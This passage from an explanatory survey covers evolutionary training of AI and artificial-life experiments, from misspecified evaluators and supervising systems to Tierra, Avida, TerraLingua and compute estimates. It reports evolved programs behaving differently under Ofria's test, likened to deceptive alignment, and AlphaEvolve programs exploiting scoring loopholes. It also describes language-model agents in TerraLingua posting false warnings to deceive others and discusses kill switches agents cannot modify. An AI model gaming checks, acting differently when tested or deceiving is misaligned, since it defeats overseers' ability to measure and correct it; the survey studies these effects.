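| 5 | 0.72 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.61 | 0.000 | 0.219 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.001 | 0.197 | 0.60 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Both populations get worse, and the one that searches more gets worse faster. The evaluator's measure nevertheless shows both improving in every generation, with the one that searches more looking much better. If the target stays the same, neither ever recovers from the loss of 0.226 nats.

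A wrong target can still help agents that start far from the right behaviour. If they had started at 0.3, moving to 0.6 would have reduced their true loss from 0.79 to 0.23. A rough measure of success may therefore work well early in training and do harm later, even if it stays the same.

In Lo and Zhao's model, the population can correct the error because the number of offspring still depends on the real environment. Any members that already behave correctly eventually outnumber the rest. If they start as one in 10,000 and the others are already at 0.6, they take about 41 generations to become half the population. If the evaluator's target is 0.85, a much smaller error, they take about 845 generations because the correct behaviour has so little advantage.

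Most evolutionary training has no such correction, because the same score guides the search and decides which agents to copy. Capture the Flag had a partial one, since selection on match results could adjust rewards that had steered agents away from winning. But if winning matches had been the wrong goal, nothing in that system could have detected it. The model is also much simpler than real training, because it reduces behaviour to a single number and assumes learning always moves directly towards the target. Its main result probably does not depend on these simplifications, since a search that uses only the evaluator's score cannot detect when that score is wrong.

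### What the supervising system does

A supervising system has at least five jobs, and existing systems already automate most of the routine work.

| Job | Examples of automation | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Matching agents with opponents or tasks | AlphaStar's prioritised opponents | How to weight the choices |
| Scoring | Software tests, match results, Vesper's AI referee | What to test and what counts as cheating |
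| Copying and removing | Population-based training, the Darwin Gödel Machine's choice of parents | The selection rule |
| Preserving diversity | Archives, Vesper's separate populations, Habitats' planner | What kinds of variety to protect |
| Stopping | Limits on rounds, time or computation | The limits, and whether to stop early |

Breeding agents towards a goal people have chosen requires scoring and copying. Neither needs a central controller, since population-based training works without one. In worlds without scoring, survival serves both purposes.

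Matching and preserving diversity can make a large difference, though they are not strictly necessary. When the Darwin Gödel Machine kept only its latest working agent, it improved by 3 percentage points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Vesper preserves diversity by running five separate populations and copying the top 10% of each to a neighbouring population after every 50 programs. This lets a successful program spread without immediately taking over all five.

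The rule for choosing parents can also be based on longer-term results than an agent's own score. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides evolution by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants. This addresses the problem of greedy selection in population-based training.

Checking for exploits is harder to automate than ranking agents. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how people use AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's system for evolving programs. Before a run begins, a critique agent looks for common loopholes in the scoring, which helps, but exploits still often emerge later. One user reported that a program had created a new type of list and redefined "length" for it.

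A supervising system's tests can create a new kind of exploit. Charles Ofria, who studies evolving computer programs at Michigan State University, wanted to keep a population of these programs from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level at first and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs.

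Ofria then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment. The organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their reproduction. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in the normal environment, any organism that would have out-reproduced its ancestors.

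These organisms show that selection can produce very simple programs that behave differently under test. This resembles deceptive alignment from the outside, but it doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition because the organisms didn't understand what a test was. The case also shows that monitoring during normal operation can catch what a separate test misses.

Stopping a run when something goes wrong is the least automated job. Vesper stops after 40 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the Darwin Gödel Machine after a set number of rounds, whether or not there is a problem. People monitored the performance and code changes of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, while isolated environments and time limits restricted what each agent could do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version might include a part that can halt the rest and that the agents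 cannot modify. Being able to stop a run does not make agents more capable, but it limits the damage if the rules or the goal turn out to be faulty.

### Direction and open-endedness

A fixed goal gives evolution a direction, but it can also eliminate intermediate steps that lead to better results. The ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent include two, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. A system that always built on the current best agent would have abandoned both lines. Keeping weaker agents in an archive makes each step depend less on the score without changing the final goal.

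A more radical response is to drop the goal altogether. Novelty search is an algorithm that has no explicit objective and selects the outcomes that differ most from the others. The idea came from Kenneth Stanley's experience with Picbreeder, a website where people evolve images by choosing which ones to breed. The eyes of an alien face he was evolving began to look like the wheels of a car, and a few steps later he had a recognisable car. Someone who had set out to breed a car would probably not have started from an alien face.

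The drawback of open-ended search is a loss of control. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) identifies designers' only indirect influence over what the search produces as a major difficulty. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that constraints may work at one stage and stop working later, so people have to keep updating them. This is a serious problem if the search moves faster than people can review it.

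Some systems compromise by fixing a standard and letting the tasks or methods change. PopuLoRA's teachers could write any programming problem that fitted the format, but earned nothing for one that no student solved. Hyperagents goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting agents rewrite the procedure that produces improvements. Agents that evolved on paper review and robotics added memory and records of past performance to this procedure. The revised procedure then helped them create better graders for maths problems, a task they had not evolved on. But the researchers kept the evaluation fixed, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. They say their results do not establish unbounded improvement.

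If agents could also rewrite the evaluation, a rising score might mean either that they had improved or that the test had become easier. To tell which, designers would need an independent measure that the agents could not edit. The more freedom a system has to choose its own goals, the more its designers depend on that measure, which is itself a kind of fixed goal.

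## Selection in worlds with no stated goal

Some researchers build worlds with no score, in which programs or simulated animals copy themselves, compete for space or food, and die. Those that leave more copies become more common, so fitness depends only on survival and reproduction. Purposeful behaviour that evolves in such a world did not come from a reward, but it may have come from the world's rules or from abilities the agents had at the start. Experiments differ a lot in how much they build into each.

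### Parasites in Tierra

The best-known early example is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray (1991) described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory, the "soup", holds 60,000 instructions. Ray put a single hand-written program of 80 instructions into it. The program did nothing except copy itself:

1. It finds the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its size.
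2. It reserves an empty block of memory of that size.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It divides. The copy gets its own simulated processor and begins the same process, while the parent starts on another copy.

Mutation comes mainly from copying errors. The simulator flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and flips bits at random throughout the soup at a lower rate. When the soup is about 80% full, a process called the reaper removes the program at the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and move up faster if they cause errors, so both age and faulty code make removal more likely.

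A program cannot write over another program, but it can run another program's code, and this rule made parasites possible. In one case, a single flipped bit turned the pattern that marks the copying routine into the pattern that marks the program's end. The mutant calculated its size as 45 and produced offspring without a copying routine. Those offspring could not reproduce alone, but they could run the routine of any neighbour within a few hundred instructions. Ray found a series of further adaptations, some of which countered earlier ones:

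| Program | Size | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, and the first parasites die out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Survives alongside resistant hosts |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copies itself, and takes over the processor of any parasite that runs its code |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Copies itself only when it is next to similar programs |
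| Cheater | 27 | Sits between two social programs and captures the processor as it passes from one to the other |

Nobody designed or rewarded any of these strategies. But there is little reason to think the individual programs have goals. A parasite can find a copying routine if one is within range, but the simulator's jump instruction does the searching, and the ancestor used the same instruction to find its own routine. As with Dennett's lectern, assuming that the parasite wants to exploit its host doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its code. Tierra shows that populations adapt, and it is very good evidence that selection without scoring can produce exploitation.

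Novelty levelled off in the longest runs, which lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions and favoured neither large nor small programs. Program sizes stayed between 80 and 89 instructions for at least 178 million instructions of running time, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another one or two million. Most communities stayed in that range, but two reached 700 to 1,400 and soon died out, probably because Ray had not lowered the mutation rate. At one error per 1,000 copied instructions, a program of 80 instructions makes an error in about 8% of its copies, while a program of 1,000 makes one error per copy on average. In one run that gave large programs extra processor time, they grew beyond 23,000 instructions, but length alone does not show that they did anything new.

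### Avida and the digital soup

Avida, which Tierra inspired, is a mixed case. Its organisms are also programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for limited space. But people choose which logic operations to reward and how large each reward is. An organism that performs one of these operations on numbers in its environment gets more processor time, so it reproduces sooner.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve. The hardest operation, EQU, checks whether two numbers match bit by bit. Populations often evolved complex operations by building on simpler ones, provided that the simpler ones also earned a bonus. No particular intermediate step was essential. The first organisms to perform a complex operation differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they also depended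 on many earlier mutations, some of which had been harmful when they first appeared.

These organisms adapted to a list of bonuses. They evolved the skill of performing EQU, but the result gives no evidence that an organism would find another way to produce the same output if its circumstances changed. The list also limits what can evolve in Avida, since an operation that is not on it earns no bonus.

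Both Tierra and Avida begin with a program that can already copy itself. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) began with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each. The system repeatedly joins two programs, runs the combined code and splits the result in half. The system itself never copies programs, so the first program reproduces only if the combined code happens to write it over the second.

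This world also has tasks. The programs live on 32 grids, and each grid has its own polynomial to calculate. A program that gets three test inputs right joins an interaction with probability

p = 1 − 0.3k/512

where k is the average number of steps it used. A correct program that needs 128 steps has a probability of 0.93, and a program that fails has 0.3. Solving the task therefore brings more chances to reproduce, but a program that solves it and cannot copy itself soon gets overwritten.

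Copying and problem-solving both evolved from the random start. The first successful copiers moved two bytes at a time and needed all 32 bytes. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later programs used a single instruction that copies a whole block, which left most of their memory free for arithmetic. They took over even without tasks because mutations broke them less often, but tasks made the takeover considerably faster.

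In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to behave differently during the test. One memory register always holds zero when programs interact, but during the test it holds the input, which is nonzero 15 times out of 16. Some programs stopped early whenever the register was nonzero, which saved steps during the test without interrupting reproduction. As with the organisms that evolved to pass Ofria's test, a simple response to a cue is enough to explain the behaviour.

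Programs solved more of the hard polynomials when Cicala and colleagues replaced evolved copying with a built-in copying rule, perhaps because they could then use all 32 bytes for arithmetic. With evolved copying, programs reached the same solutions by more varied routes.

### Foraging with evolved networks

Programs in a soup have little to perceive, but the simulated animals in Polyworld, which the computer scientist Larry Yaeger introduced in 1994, have colour vision and neural networks. Genes set the layout of each network, and its connections change during the animal's life through a simple form of learning. The animals move, eat, fight and mate. Everything they do uses energy, and they die when it runs out. Each child inherits a mixture of its two parents' genes, with random mutations.

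Polyworld populations evolved foraging and other recognisable ways of life. In one version, giving birth cost no energy, and a population evolved that stayed in one place, mated and ate its young. Yaeger often started runs with a hand-written fitness score and switched it off once the population could sustain itself. In later experiments, selection increased the complexity of the animals' neural networks under some conditions and held it steady under others.

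Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler version of this idea on a much larger scale in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Their worlds are grids of up to 1,024 × 1,024 squares, with populations of more than 60,000 agents. Each agent has its own small network, has no memory and doesn't learn during its life. It needs water, energy and a material called biomass, and it can die from shortages, attacks or old age. It can reproduce once it has gathered enough to share with a child, which gets a copy of the parent's network with small random changes.

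One experiment simulated a beach. Agents that wandered out of the sea often could not find their way back, so they died on land and left their biomass there. In a typical run without a compass, nearly all the biomass ended up on land and the population died out after about 185,000 steps. In a similar run with a compass, at around 150,000 steps some agents began travelling inland to eat and then returning to the water. They had cleared the beach by 200,000 steps, and the population stayed largely stable for the rest of the two million steps. With a compass, this behaviour evolved in every run on grids of 256 × 256 or larger, but less reliably on smaller ones.

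A fixed habit, rather than a goal, might be enough to explain how the agents get food and return to water. On other maps, all four populations with a compass evolved the behaviour on an island, as did all four on an isthmus, compared with three of four beside a channel and two of four around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that the island and isthmus are easier because walking straight east or west always leads back to water. On those maps, an agent that walks east when it is dry would do as well as one that seeks water, just as the corridor program that always turned right did as well as the one that sensed the cheese. Moving the sea after evolution would help to distinguish the two, but the experiments did not include this test.

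Agents that could see a 7 × 7 patch around them provide better evidence of goal-directedness. They moved less, ate more and formed larger and steadier populations than agents that had only a compass. They also attacked less often, and about 75% of their attacks killed something. Moving to food wherever it comes into view meets the behavioural definition of goal-directedness in the same small way as turning towards cheese. But these figures are population averages, so they support this reading without testing it in individual agents.

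The size of the world seems to matter because a larger population is less likely to die out from an early accident, so useful behaviour has more time to become established. Aaron Walsman, who led the research, gives this explanation in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, and says the work is not meant to provide a new way of engineering AI in the near term.

### Goals in the rules for dying

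Even without rewards, designers decide what kills an agent. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021) made survival depend on performance in standard games and robot tasks. The organisms are small neural networks that live in a row of cells. At every step, each organism has some chance of placing a mutated copy in a neighbouring cell, if that cell is empty. Organisms that live longer therefore leave more copies.

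In the simplest task, an organism dies if it lets a pole fall off a moving cart. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 steps on average. After about 300, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its copies soon filled all 32 cells. It pushes the cart one way or the other depending on how the pole leans, so it meets the behavioural definition. The results in Atari games were stranger:

| Game | What kills the organism | What evolved |
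|---|---|---|
| Pong | The opponent scores | It holds its paddle where the opponent always returns the ball, so the rally never ends |
| Boxing | The opponent takes the lead | It stays ahead but avoids reaching 100 points, which would end the match |
| Space Invaders | The game ends, whether in defeat or victory | It destroys every alien but one and dodges the last one's fire |
| Pong with hunger | The opponent scores, or the organism goes too long without scoring | It finds a position from which it sometimes scores and cannot lose a point |
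| BattleZone with hunger | It loses five lives or goes too long without destroying an enemy | It dodges fire and destroys a median of 102 enemy vehicles |

The organisms in the first three games avoided winning because it would have ended or shortened their lives. This shows that selection for survival does not produce the goal people associate with a game. The organisms also differed greatly in how goal-directed they were. The Space Invaders organism responds to each shot, while the motionless Pong paddle is more like Kenton and colleagues' rock, which blocks a pipe only because it happens to be the right size.

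Schmidgall and Hays say that their organisms solve problems "without any notion of reward or objectives". That is true of the organisms but less true of the experiments, because when an organism must score to avoid starving, the designers have reintroduced the game's objective as a condition for survival. Without hunger, the BattleZone organisms drove around aimlessly and avoided the other tanks.

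Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, took the opposite approach and made replication the explicit objective. At every step, a living agent i receives the reward

rᵢ = Σⱼ k(i, j)

where the sum runs over all living agents, including itself, and k(i, j) is the share of genes that i and j have in common. An agent with one living child that shares half its genes, and no other relatives, receives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. When an agent dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with later copies counting for less.

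Five families of agents competed on a grid, with every child an exact genetic copy of its parent. An agent that killed another got half the victim's food. The families' behaviour went through four stages:

1. Agents learned to survive and attacked everyone they met.
2. They became good enough at finding food to reproduce, and violence within families peaked as relatives met more often.
3. They began to spare relatives, and lifespans reached their maximum.
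4. Old, infertile agents let younger relatives kill and eat them, which raised the population but shortened lives.

Abrantes and colleagues also trained families with an evolutionary algorithm that scored each family by its size. When these families shared a world with families trained by reinforcement learning, the latter consistently drove them to extinction. The evolutionary algorithm was not designed for opponents that change, so this result is weak evidence against evolutionary methods in general.

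The self-sacrifice is striking because it helps the family at the individual's expense. But training rewarded these agents for replication, so their behaviour does not show what selection without a score would produce. Each agent could also see a number for how closely it was related to each neighbour. The agents may simply have spared neighbours with high numbers, which would look the same as caring about their own genes. Giving strangers false numbers would test whether the agents relied on anything else.

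### Agents that start with human knowledge

Of the agents in this group, those in TerraLingua most clearly pursue goals, but they started with abilities learned from human text. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a 50 × 50 grid that begins with 20 agents, each controlled by the language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The agents use energy, eat, talk, steal and share, and each lives for at most 100 steps. They can spend energy to create offspring, and they can leave written notes for others to read, copy or change.

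The agents wrote down aims and plans, and coordinated to carry them out. One posted a false warning that food was sparse in the south, and wrote in its reasoning that it hoped the others would stay away. Deceiving others to keep a food source fits almost any definition of goal-directed behaviour.

But evolution did not produce this ability, because the network's weights never changed. Offspring inherited only a set of personality traits, such as openness and dominance, with random mutations, and these traits were included in the model's prompt. The runs lasted at most 3,000 steps, or 30 full lifetimes. The figures in the table are averages over five runs per condition.

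| Condition | Length of run in steps | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No guidance beyond the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Encouraged to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Unable to read notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Given 20 steps of history instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Given 20 steps of history and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |

Populations without any guidance lasted almost as long as the standard ones. This suggests that the model already tended to pursue survival, presumably because of its training. Agents encouraged to be creative wrote more notes but neglected to eat and reproduce, and they died out quickly. A few words of instruction apparently affected behaviour more than mutation did, though there were only five runs per condition.

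### Proposed requirements for continued novelty

The artificial-life researchers Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four conditions that a world must meet if evolution in it is to stay open-ended:

- Individuals must meet some minimum requirement before they reproduce, such as gathering enough food.
- New kinds of individual must create new ways of meeting that requirement.
- Individuals must determine for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
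- The possible size and complexity of individuals must have no built-in limit.

The first condition usually takes the form of limited resources. TerraLingua offers some support for it. Among populations with 20 steps of history, those with scarce food lasted 755 steps, compared with 419 for those with plentiful food. But a minimum requirement can be too strict for anything to survive, so scarcity helps only within limits.

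Parasites in Tierra illustrate the second condition, since each host created an opportunity for a program that could not live without it. Ray also tested, with mutation switched off, how parasites affected variety. Without parasites, eight of the 20 sizes of host program remained after 30 million instructions. When he added one type of parasite, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

Separate niches can create such opportunities too. When Cicala and colleagues isolated their 32 grids completely, programs solved nothing harder than a straight-line function. When 5% of interactions were with partners from anywhere in the world, solutions to easy tasks spread to other grids and became starting points for harder tasks. At 50%, the populations solved fewer tasks than at 5%. Neither giving one task a population 32 times as large nor giving partial credit for nearly right answers made up for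 the missing niches.

Sharma (2026) tested several proposed requirements in turn in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*. The platform, Genesis, has 512 agents on a grid of reacting chemicals, where they can move, stay idle or secrete a chemical. The system rejects offspring whose genomes cost too much to maintain. Apart from charges for particular features, a genome of length L costs

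M = 0.005 × L^1.5

so a length of 100 costs 5 and a length of 400 costs 40. One regulator loosens or tightens the constraints to keep 70% to 90% of the population viable. Another removes lineages that have become too dominant and brings back old genomes when novelty falls.

In the first experiment, Sharma gradually removed an energy-based score over 2,000 generations. Seven of 12 populations kept evolving until the run ended at 10,000 generations, but complexity stopped rising in all seven. Without either one of the regulators, more than 90% of runs failed.

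The second experiment tested whether agents could exceed this limit by changing their surroundings. In 10 of the 20 runs, the chemicals that agents secreted stayed in the environment. In the other 10, agents used the same amount of energy but the chemicals never appeared. Complexity did not grow in either group over 50,000 generations. A changing environment is therefore not enough to increase complexity, at least when the agents' behaviour does not respond to the changes.

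Sharma then replaced the fixed genetic alphabet with small networks that could grow by mutation, and partly protected new kinds of network from established competitors. In a later version, where the environments also evolved, the agents' networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467 in 5,000 generations. When networks were capped at 52 nodes, progress stopped at generation 1,200. This comparison supports the fourth condition, but the reported tests used a single random seed. The large network also kept working after Sharma removed 80% of its connections, so the growth may have been largely redundant.

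Designers' preferences shape Genesis more than its description suggests. The companion paper, *Genesis* (2026), describes a system that selects survivors by comparing their energy efficiency, their success in acquiring resources and the stability of their interactions. No single number ranks the agents, but the designers still chose these criteria. The regulator that restores old genomes also supplies some of the novelty that the experiment is meant to find.

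### Measuring novelty

Counting new types is the easiest measure. One of Ray's runs produced programs of 1,180 different sizes, and 367 of those sizes reached a population of at least five. But random mutation can keep producing new types forever without any of them mattering.

Better measures look for novelty that lasts. In 1998, Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed comparing how long new components survive with how long they would survive in a shadow version of the same run, where chance decides which individuals reproduce. Genesis uses three measures:

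- Activity is the share of genetic changes that persist for more than 500 generations. Sharma counts a run as sustained if this stays at 10% or more.
- Complexity depends on how far a standard compression program can shorten a record of the agents' behaviour. Repetitive behaviour compresses well.
- Diversity depends on how close each agent is to its ten nearest neighbours in a space of behavioural features.

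Sharma argues that open-ended growth requires complexity to keep rising, and no Genesis experiment has met that standard. Measuring complexity by compression also has a weakness. Random behaviour is very hard to compress, so a population of agents that act at random could score high on complexity.

*TerraLingua* uses a language model to compare each new note with all the earlier ones and score its novelty from 0 to 5, averaged over five attempts. The model also traces which earlier notes influenced the new one. It can detect a new idea in different words, which a compression program would miss. The agents never see the scores, so they can't learn to game them. But the model, like the agents, learned from human text, and it may overlook novelty that people would not recognise.

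None of these measures distinguishes a new goal from a new way of reaching an old one. The cheater in Tierra would count as novel under most of them, because it was a new kind of program that reproduced in a new way. But selection favoured it because it left copies, just as it had favoured its 80-instruction ancestor.

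## What biological evolution shows, and what it would cost to repeat

Selection in artificial worlds has so far produced fairly simple behaviour. The best evidence that it can produce more complex behaviour is that natural selection produced animals with goals. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines an ambitious form of this argument, which is that engineers can probably produce human intelligence because unguided evolution did. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight, where birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people built aircraft.

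The argument may mean only that intelligence is not too hard to design by some method. Or it may mean that an evolutionary algorithm would produce intelligence on a fast enough computer. Both versions assume that the evolution of intelligence on Earth was not an extraordinary fluke.

### Observers exist only where evolution succeeded

The fact that humans evolved doesn't show, by itself, that intelligence evolves easily. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone able to ask how easily it evolves would live on a planet where it had.

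The force of this objection depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. All observers who evolved will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however rarely that happens, so its evolution here favours neither view. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This multiplies the odds of easy intelligence over the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ view by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and some people object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

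Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that counts even under the self-sampling assumption. Observers must find that every step needed to produce them happened at least once, but those steps need not have happened again in other species. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

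The timing of human evolution also suggests that it did not need hundreds of very improbable steps. If evolution had to complete n such steps in order, the chance of finishing them by time t is proportional to tⁿ. People appeared after roughly four-fifths of the period in which Earth can support life. With seven steps, about 21% of the planets that complete them while they can support life would do so this early (0.8⁷). With 100 steps, only about two in ten billion would.

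The evolution of intelligence could still have involved a few lucky steps that we haven't detected. Octopuses, crows and people all inherited nervous systems from their common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented that by taking over the niche.

The objection is much weaker against the claim that selection can produce goal-directed agents. Betty changed what she did to reach the same outcome, and animals in several distantly related lineages do this too. The main remaining doubt is about the origin of nervous systems, and engineers partly avoid that step by starting with artificial neural networks. The existence argument is therefore strong for goal-directedness and weaker for human-level intelligence. It doesn't show that the goals will match what selection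 favoured. Humans, for example, use contraception even though selection favoured reproduction.

### How much computation evolution used

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how many arithmetic operations all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

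| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Animals alive at any time | 10²¹ | The number of nematodes, a group of small worms |
| Operations per second in each | 10⁴ | A nematode's nervous system |
| Duration in seconds | 10¹⁶ | The time since the first neurons |
| Total operations | 10⁴¹ | The product of the three |

Nematodes are a reasonable stand-in for all animals because there are so many of them. Together they perform about 10²⁵ operations per second, compared with 7 × 10²⁴ for seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ each.

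The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 language model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On Cotra's figures, that much computation would cover 50 seconds of evolution, and all of evolution would take 200 trillion times as much. Some runs in 2026 were probably bigger, but a few times more computation hardly changes the comparison.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training computation has grown fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, closing the gap between Grok 4 and evolution would take about 20 years, and the trend may not last that long. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the centre would need about two trillion years to do the full computation.

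However, matching the amount of computation evolution used is almost certainly unnecessary. AlphaStar's training used less computation than one second of evolution. Cotra points out that if computation were a good guide to ability, AlphaStar should be only about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals with neurons. She gave the evolution estimate a weight of just 10% in her forecast, and thought there was a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough for transformative AI, even with 2020 methods.

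The estimate is also for very capable AI, and simple goal-directed behaviour takes far less computation to evolve. Schmidgall and Hays's population needed only about 300 organisms to produce one that could balance a pole.

### The assumptions that matter most

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counts the neurons but not the world around them. Neurons respond to stimuli, so anyone who wanted to repeat evolution would have to simulate those too. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected estimates of how much this and other changes would matter:

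| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| Add a fairly simple simulated world | Still about 10⁴¹ |
| Convert all the sunlight reaching Earth into operations, at the efficiency of a living body | At most 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| The same, at the highest efficiency physics allows | At most 10⁴⁵ |
| Allow for the selection effect on observers | Up to 10⁴⁷ |
| Simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ |

The computation needed to simulate the environment ranges from negligible to infeasible, depending on how detailed it is. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 500 billion operations per second, so running it for the whole of evolution would add only 5 × 10²⁷ operations. Nobody knows how detailed a world has to be before intelligence can evolve in it, but Shulman and Bostrom doubt that it would have to resemble nature closely, since an artificial environment could test reasoning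 much more directly.

The amount of computation engineers could save is just as uncertain. Much of natural selection acted on things unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Engineers could avoid much of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom say the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). It would take a saving of about 14 orders of magnitude to reach the scale of Grok 4. The estimate therefore depends much more on how detailed the simulated world must be and how much waste is avoidable than on the number of nematodes.

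According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly because she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when in fact their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Her choice of biological comparison mattered much less. Ordinary training has improved so quickly that few developers have a reason to repeat evolution from the beginning.

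### Why selection needs so many trials

A match between two equally good players is equally likely to go either way, so its result provides one bit of information, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. If one player wins 90% of the time, the average falls to 0.47 bits. Suppose each of a network's million weights had to take one of two values, and match results were the only information about which. Finding the right combination would take at least a million even matches, and a million would be enough only if each result gave a full bit of new information about the weights.

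A gradient is much more informative when each example comes with a correct answer. One backward calculation through the network takes only a few times as much compute as running it, and it gives the direction in which to adjust every weight.

The difference is smaller in reinforcement learning. An agent that trains only on wins and losses gets the same single bit per match. But the gradient calculation also uses the network's structure to work out how each weight affected each action. It can make all the winner's actions slightly more likely without trying out changes to the weights, although it doesn't identify which of those actions won the match.

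Random changes have no such guide. In a network with d weights, a random step typically has only about 1/√d of its length in the direction that improves the score fastest. For 7 billion weights, that is about 1/84,000.

### Letting learning do most of the work

Evolution reduced the computation needed by producing animals that learn. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, while the brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ connections. Genes therefore can't specify each connection separately, and much of what an adult knows must come from experience. Cotra estimates that a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years, 17 orders of magnitude fewer than evolution did. Learning needs so much less computation only because evolution had already produced a brain that learns well.

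AI developers can similarly start from a pretrained model. A language model contains a great deal of human knowledge before selection begins, so selection only has to find improvements close to what the model can already do. AlphaStar's league benefited in a similar way because its networks first learned to imitate human players.

### Evolution strategies on large models

Evolution strategies are a family of methods that train a network by testing randomly altered copies of it. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives their objective as the average reward of the altered copies:

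maximise E[R(θ + σε)]

Here θ is the list of weights, R is the reward, ε is random noise and σ sets its size. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied a simple version to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. At each step, they tested 30 altered copies and updated the parent:

θ(new) = θ + (α/N) Σ Zₙεₙ

N is the number of copies, and Zₙ is how many standard deviations copy n scored above or below the average. The parent therefore moves towards the changes in the better copies and away from those in the worse ones. Earlier work used 10,000 copies or more on much smaller networks.

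They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The table compares the method with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO scores each answer relative to other attempts at the same problem, here in groups of 30.

| Percentage correct | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
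| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

In most cases, evolution strategies needed less than a fifth as many trial answers as reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy. They also use less memory because they need no backward calculation.

The advantage has been smaller on other tasks. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, using five models. Plain evolution strategies averaged 72.1%, GRPO averaged 73.3%, and a version of evolution strategies that accounted for each problem's difficulty averaged 73.5%. Evolution strategies are therefore a serious alternative to reinforcement learning, but Countdown probably exaggerates their lead.

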